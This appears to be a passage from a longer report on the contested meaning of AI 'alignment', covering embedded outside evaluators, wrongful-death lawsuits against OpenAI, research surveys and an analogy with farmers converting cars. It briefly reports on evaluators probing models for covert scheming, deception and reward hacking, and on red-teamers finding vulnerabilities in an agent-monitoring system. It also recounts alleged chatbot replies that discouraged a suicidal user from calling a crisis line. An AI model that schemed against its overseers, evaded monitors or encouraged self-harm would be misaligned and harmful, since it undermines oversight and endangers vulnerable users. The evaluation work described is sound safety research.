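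Anthropic's position softened within days. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR and three other groups. The main terms of five of the arrangements, as reported by NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, are as follows:

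| Evaluator and developer | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to the company's own risk assessors, but not to customer data or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the company's account of chemical and biological risks | Anthropic must approve publication. |
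| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, testing whether models work against their developer | Two public reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests | Will report to both OpenAI and the public. |

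Anthropic's terms for METR come close to what Amodei promised. Anthropic's shift in position also suggests that evaluators have some bargaining power. Few groups have METR's expertise and reputation, and Anthropic would have been embarrassed to promise independent evaluation and then have the best-known evaluator walk away.

OpenAI's terms are further from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who contact it but are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to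 deepen the relationships over time.

Those conversations matter because employees may know about undocumented problems. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make the evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI is right about the firings.

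Observers disagree about whether anyone forced OpenAI to act. Mowshowitz gives it credit for letting evaluators in when nobody was forcing it to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that political pressure did force it, citing OpenAI's statement that the work supports its commitments under the White House accord. The accord is voluntary, so "forced" is too strong, but OpenAI wasn't acting entirely freely, because it also faced public anger over the Hugging Face attack and had to match a promise from its closest rival. California's lawsuit against the company, filed in the week of the announcement, can't be the main cause, because OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts.

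The evaluators' work has already produced useful results. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But METR had published a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, so developers were permitting such work before their September promises.

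None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Two weeks before Anthropic admitted METR, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the scheme "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on companies' decisions. The evaluators have gained some power to contradict a company in public, using evidence that only its staff could previously see. This modestly expands the group of people who can judge a developer's claims, but the developer still decides how to respond.

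The evaluators also work mostly within the developers' understanding of alignment. Apollo is checking whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. These are serious problems, and many of the evaluators were worried about them long before OpenAI invited them. But none of the announced projects focuses on whether users become dependent on a chatbot or whether Black patients get worse advice from it.

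### Absorption and learning

When a company changes a rule because its critics were right, it adopts their demand but writes the new rule itself and keeps the power to change it again. This fits the definition of absorption, but it is also how any sensible organisation learns. If every voluntary improvement counted as absorption, a developer could avoid absorbing criticism only by ignoring it or by giving up authority.

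One way to tell learning from absorption is to compare what the company did with what its critics asked for, then see whether it keeps to the change when doing so becomes expensive. Users objected to flattery from OpenAI's model in April 2025, and by the company's own measure its next major model flattered people less. That looks more like learning than absorption, although an outside measurement would be better evidence. Anthropic's pledge to pause initially gave its supporters much of what they wanted, but the company didn't keep it. Altman's "employee-like access" had already narrowed by the time the first evaluators arrived.

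The distinction matters less to critics who object mainly to who makes the decisions. Suppose a psychiatrist complains that a chatbot praises people for stopping their medication, and the developer retrains it. If the change lasts, she has succeeded in protecting patients. But if she wanted doctors to have a say in what chatbots tell patients, she has only persuaded the company once and must hope to persuade it again next time.

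Apollo's work at OpenAI could provide a better test than the announcements. Apollo will examine the claim, among others, that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to undermine the company's safeguards. If Apollo reports that the training did encourage this, the announced terms do not require OpenAI to change it.

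## Whether the meaning is still open

Apollo has a working definition of alignment for the length of its project at OpenAI, since it knows which behaviours it is looking for. But the public uses the word to praise or blame AI systems, researchers define it so that they can measure it, developers turn it into rules for training, and courts may have to decide what the law requires of a model. The meaning can be settled for any one of these uses while it stays open for the others.

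### Where closure could happen

The public meaning of "alignment" would be closed if people with opposing interests used the word without explanation and understood one another, as cyclists did with "safety bicycle" by 1898. Readers might still dispute a report that a chatbot was misaligned, but they wouldn't need to ask what it was supposed to be aligned with. The response to the attack on Hugging Face came fairly close to this, because OpenAI ended up agreeing with outside critics that the attack was a failure of alignment, but commentators had first argued about what kind of failure it was.

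For the research definition of alignment to be settled, safety and ethics researchers would have to accept the same test, so that a good score persuaded them all. They have no such test, and frequently citing one company's definition does not replace one.

A developer has to temporarily settle what alignment means whenever it trains a model, because its raters need instructions. For that meaning to stay settled, rival companies would have to agree on contested cases and keep the same answers from one model to the next. But OpenAI has revised its Model Spec at least five times since May 2024, and Chinese models must refuse questions that American ones answer.

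The legal standard would be settled if a statute or an appeal court's ruling stated what developers owe people and other courts followed it. The ruling wouldn't need to mention alignment, since a finding that a chatbot's design was defective could constrain developers just as much. China's examination for chatbots has largely settled this question there. In the United States, one court has described Anthropic's training of Claude as alignment and another as manipulation.

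### Five standards for the same model

Current texts set quite different standards for how a model should act. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) defines sociotechnical alignment by whether a system's behaviour is socially desirable. Kristie Carrier's lawyers set another standard in *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns the suicide of her daughter Alice. They accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, claims that don't depend on the word "alignment".

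| Text | What it requires of a model | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Follow OpenAI's rules and, within them, other people's instructions | OpenAI |
| The 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic | Be helpful, honest and harmless | In Anthropic's early work, mostly paid raters |
| Dönmez and Falenska | Behave as a society finds desirable, for example fairly and respectfully | The people whose judgements the researchers choose to represent |
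| The European code of practice | Avoid risks from misalignment with human intent and, separately, with human values | The developer, then the European Commission |
| *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* | Have reasonable safeguards, even if the model works as its maker intended | A jury |

Carrier's lawyers allege, but have not proved, that when Alice said she didn't want to call a crisis line, GPT-4o agreed and told her that such lines could "feel downright dangerous". If human intent means what a user has just said she wants, the reply was aligned with it. But the reply fairly clearly failed the other standards, including OpenAI's own, since the company had told its models not to encourage self-harm.

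It is harder to agree on what the chatbot should have done instead. The lawyers complain that OpenAI never alerted a crisis provider or Alice's family. An alert might have saved her. But she was an adult, and a company that passes on private conversations overrides the user's wishes and may deter other people from confiding in anyone. Someone judging harmlessness could favour an alert that someone judging helpfulness could oppose. Dönmez and Falenska's definition doesn't settle the matter until somebody decides whose idea of desirable behaviour applies, and parents and their adult children may disagree about that.

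Rules within a single specification can also be in tension. In *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers say that OpenAI created an "unresolvable contradiction" when it told ChatGPT to keep talking to users about self-harm without reinforcing it. People who answer crisis lines do both, so the instructions were compatible in principle, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI had trained a model that could follow both.

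Even plaintiffs who are all suing OpenAI rely on opposite standards. The four nonprofits that sued in November complain that models do not consistently act as their makers intend. Carrier's lawyers write that the chatbot "performed exactly as OpenAI intended". Both accusations could be true, since they concern different behaviour. But a court that judged models only by whether they acted as the developer intended would have to clear OpenAI of the conduct that Carrier's lawyers allege.

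### What researchers and users mean

Dönmez and Falenska start from an observation in earlier work that "alignment" is often a catch-all for contested aims, from keeping users engaged to making a system socially acceptable. The Raines and Carrier say that keeping users engaged made GPT-4o dangerous. Two groups can therefore both use the word "alignment" when one is aiming for something the other considers a failure.

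Dönmez and Falenska studied how researchers specify their aims by searching 37,260 abstracts, published between 2022 and 2025, from an archive of research on language technology. They narrowed these to 281 papers on the social side of alignment, and annotators labelled what the researchers were trying to align in each one. The most common label was "underspecified", meaning the abstract didn't clearly state a target.

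Of the papers, 75 treat alignment as fitting models to people's preferences, 45 as measuring and reducing bias, and 32 as keeping models safe when users try to misuse them. Another 66 are about values, morality or culture. The remaining 63 deal with personalisation, transfer between languages, or factual consistency.

The "underspecified" label probably exaggerates the vagueness, since researchers may explain in the paper what they left out of the abstract. But Dönmez and Falenska also closely read all the papers on values, morality and culture. Some used established theories from social science, while others applied "values" to whatever they could train into a model or measure in it. This is good evidence that the research definition is still open, at least among the language-technology researchers the survey covers.

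The survey also shows how one meaning of alignment might become settled even if few people ever defend it. Safety researchers often take their standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suit a different population. If enough researchers reuse the same data, one group's judgements can become the normal measure of alignment.

Researchers have less evidence about what users mean by alignment. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues asked 12 researchers from different disciplines to keep diaries of misalignment while using chatbots as research assistants. The participants then discussed their entries in four workshops and designed ways for users to respond to misalignment.

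Many entries described ordinary failures, such as ChatGPT inventing sources or offering code fixes that didn't work. Others described answers that took a narrower view of the world than the user wanted. One participant asked for publications on antislavery movements in general and received mostly American material. Another was planning research on mental health and received the objection that her study would leave out people in the middle of a crisis. She considered that advice unethical.

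Some participants treated not using the chatbot as a way of achieving alignment, and one proposed a daily limit on use. Developers' tests are badly suited to capture this meaning. They score the answers a model gives, so they can't detect a user's decision that she was better off not using the model.

The study does not show what users mean by alignment without prompting. Arzberger and colleagues told participants to record moments when a response "didn't quite fit the situation", which invites complaints about botched tasks. The participants were twelve academics recruited through personal networks, so they can't represent people who use a chatbot as a companion. Their answers do suggest that a profession can add its own standards, since they worried about research integrity and replicability, which a general-purpose specification may treat as minor.

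### Whether openness serves the powerful

Wide disagreement about what alignment means does not necessarily refute the claim that developers control the meaning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that a word with several meanings can be more useful to a company than a word with one.

Many words are polysemous, meaning they have several related senses, and this is usually innocent. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic when it lets speakers benefit from a sense they can later deny having meant. Nobody has to plan the misunderstanding, as long as it is foreseeable and brings in funding, publicity or sales.

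They coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while still being able to fall back on the technical one. One of their examples is a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers left open whether the model was actually reasoning, but used the phrase "elicits reasoning" in their title.

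In their account, "alignment" suggests to the public and policymakers a moral harmony between AI and human values. In practice, developers usually measure something much narrower, such as a reward model's prediction of what raters prefer. Developers can therefore "gesture toward ethical assurance" while committing only to the narrower result. LaCroix and colleagues add that engineers used to call unintended behaviour a bug, a word that implies nothing about human values. On this view, "alignment" has several fairly definite meanings, which vary by audience, whereas an empty signifier has no fixed meaning.

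Two earlier cases fit this argument. The European Parliament reportedly chose Anthropic's models because the company called them value-aligned, and Judge Lin relied on Anthropic's evidence when she described its training as alignment. In both cases, the broad sense of "alignment" helped Anthropic in its dealings with people who had power over it.

But LaCroix and colleagues analyzed language and did not measure what the public or officials understand by "alignment". Their argument also depends on developers being able to retreat from the broad sense of the word. If outsiders can hold a developer to that sense, using it carries a risk as well as an advantage.

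Developers do not always retreat to a narrow definition of alignment when criticised. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have argued that its models were aligned in a narrow sense because they had pursued the test's goal, but it accepted the criticism. It was less accommodating when the Raines sued. Its defence of "misuse" relied on its terms of use rather than on any general promise of safety.

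Carrier's lawyers are trying to enforce such a promise. They quote Altman's reply when Jan Leike said safety had lost out to "shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do and said, "we are committed to doing it," but the lawyers allege that he did not do it. They may struggle because American courts generally treat vague assurances as sales talk. The states' demand for models "aligned with human values" would be similarly hard to enforce because it is so broad.

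Relying on the narrow sense doesn't fully protect developers either. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports a family's allegation that ChatGPT gave their son personalised advice about drugs which "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics". The plaintiffs are trying to hold the company to its technical standard. Outsiders can thus use either sense against developers, though no court has yet held a developer to the broad one.

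LaCroix and colleagues want researchers to replace misleading terms with literal ones. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who suggested in the 1970s that a programmer should give part of a program a meaningless name such as G0034 and then try to convince people that it understood anything. Replacing "alignment" with a literal term could hurt the critics. If a company claimed only to have raised a reward score, a patient who received worse advice because of her dialect could not accuse it of breaking its word. The broad sense of "alignment" gives her grounds for that accusation, though it doesn't yet give her a remedy.

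### When farmers turned cars into engines

A meaning can also reopen after it has apparently settled. Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, describe how this happened to the car in the rural United States. Pinch had helped devise the theory of closure, which made closure look too final and gave little account of power. He and Kline wrote partly to correct these weaknesses.

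By 1909 carmakers had settled on a basic design, a large car with a front engine and rear-wheel drive. City drivers saw the car as a means of transport, but farmers had already found other uses for it. In 1903 a Kansas farmer, George Schmidt, advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker* to block up the back axle and run a belt from a wheel to a corn sheller, saw or pump. Others used their cars to haul crops or power washing machines. In 1915 a farmer in Maine used his for so many jobs that the tax assessors couldn't decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or farm machinery.

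Most manufacturers disliked this. When the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven of them in 1906, six firmly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the gears. Ford was friendlier and for years published stories about farmers who had put its Model T to work. Smaller firms saw a market. Kline and Pinch count 22 companies that made kits for converting a car into a tractor, at prices from $97.50 to $350.

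Ford became less tolerant of altered cars as it brought out its own truck and tractor. In 1916 it told dealers they would lose their dealerships if they converted its cars into trucks. Sales of truck kits kept rising, and in 1918 the company warned owners that altering their cars would void the warranty. Unlike farmers, dealers depended on Ford and had to obey or find other business. One kit maker was still advertising in 1940.

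Better machines did more than threats to stop farmers from ploughing and grinding grain with their cars. Manufacturers developed smaller, cheaper tractors, and from the 1930s federal loans helped farmers buy equipment. By the early 1950s farmers had switched to tractors and pickup trucks.

The manufacturers got back the meaning they preferred and sold farmers more vehicles. Under the critics' fourth premise, this counts as absorbing the challenge. But the farmers also got machines that did the work better, partly because they had shown what they needed, and most were probably pleased.

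The dispute over what alignment means could end in a similar way, with a different product for each meaning. A developer might sell a blunt model to engineers, a warmer one as a companion and a permissive one to the military, each aligned by its buyer's standard. Anthropic was already moving in this direction when it gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy than it gave ordinary customers. But the tractor satisfied farmers because they were its buyers. People under military surveillance, or in districts where software keeps sending the police, don't buy the model that affects them, so no company has a commercial reason to build one around what they mean by alignment.

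### Models that stay with their makers

The comparison with cars fails most clearly on who keeps the product. A farmer kept his car in his own yard, where Ford could not stop him from jacking it up. ChatGPT runs on computers OpenAI controls, and the company can change or withdraw a model while people are using it.

Alice Carrier's case shows how much this matters. Her mother's lawyers accept that ChatGPT responded appropriately when she mentioned suicide in March 2024. They blame GPT-4o, which replaced that model in May, and OpenAI's updates to it over the following year. OpenAI could remotely change a product people were already using, which Ford could not do with the Model T.

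OpenAI's control also affects what outsiders can learn afterwards. The family in the overdose case wants the court to remove the model from consumer use and to pause ChatGPT Health until independent reviewers examine its safety. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*, OpenAI replied that the teenager had used an earlier version that is no longer available. Withdrawing a dangerous model protects other users, but it also prevents outsiders from testing it unless the company or a court gives them access.

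Users can still give a hosted model a new meaning. Alice Carrier started with technical questions, such as how to open a partition on a USB drive, but by March 2024 she was telling ChatGPT about her loneliness and a painful breakup. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which the lawyers say it designed to win such trust. She seems to have begun treating the chatbot as a confidant before the design changes the lawyers blame, although OpenAI may then have encouraged her.

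Who created that use matters legally. OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT resembles the carmakers' objection to farmers putting belts on the back wheels, while both families' lawyers say the company built the product for intimate conversation. Unlike the carmakers, who could only guess how most farmers used their cars, OpenAI stores its users' conversations, so it could have noticed the new use and decided whether to encourage it.

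### Models that anyone can download

Openly released models give users back some of the freedom the farmer had. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with suitable computers can run or retrain a copy. The developer can't update or withdraw that copy. Perplexity acted much like the firms that sold conversion kits when it retrained DeepSeek's model to answer questions the model had avoided.

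This weakens the critics' first premise, since people other than the original developer can change the rules a model follows, but they need the means. Farm men could convert their cars because many already maintained steam engines and other machinery. Retraining a large model takes expertise and expensive hardware, which a hospital might pay for but most of its patients couldn't. A defence ministry could pay more easily than either, and with an open model it could remove a restriction without negotiating with a supplier such as Anthropic.

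People who understand alignment as human control may consider open release a failure in itself, because the developer can no longer correct the model or switch it off everywhere. Retraining can remove safeguards as easily as it can remove censorship. Yet many of the ethics critics object to the developer's monopoly over correction, so they may see the same release as a fairer distribution of control.

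Open release also complicates the legal standard, because a court may have to decide who is responsible for a model after someone else has altered it. Voiding the warranty, as Ford did with altered cars, would not settle this for a chatbot, because a warranty is between the maker and the owner, and the person harmed may be neither.
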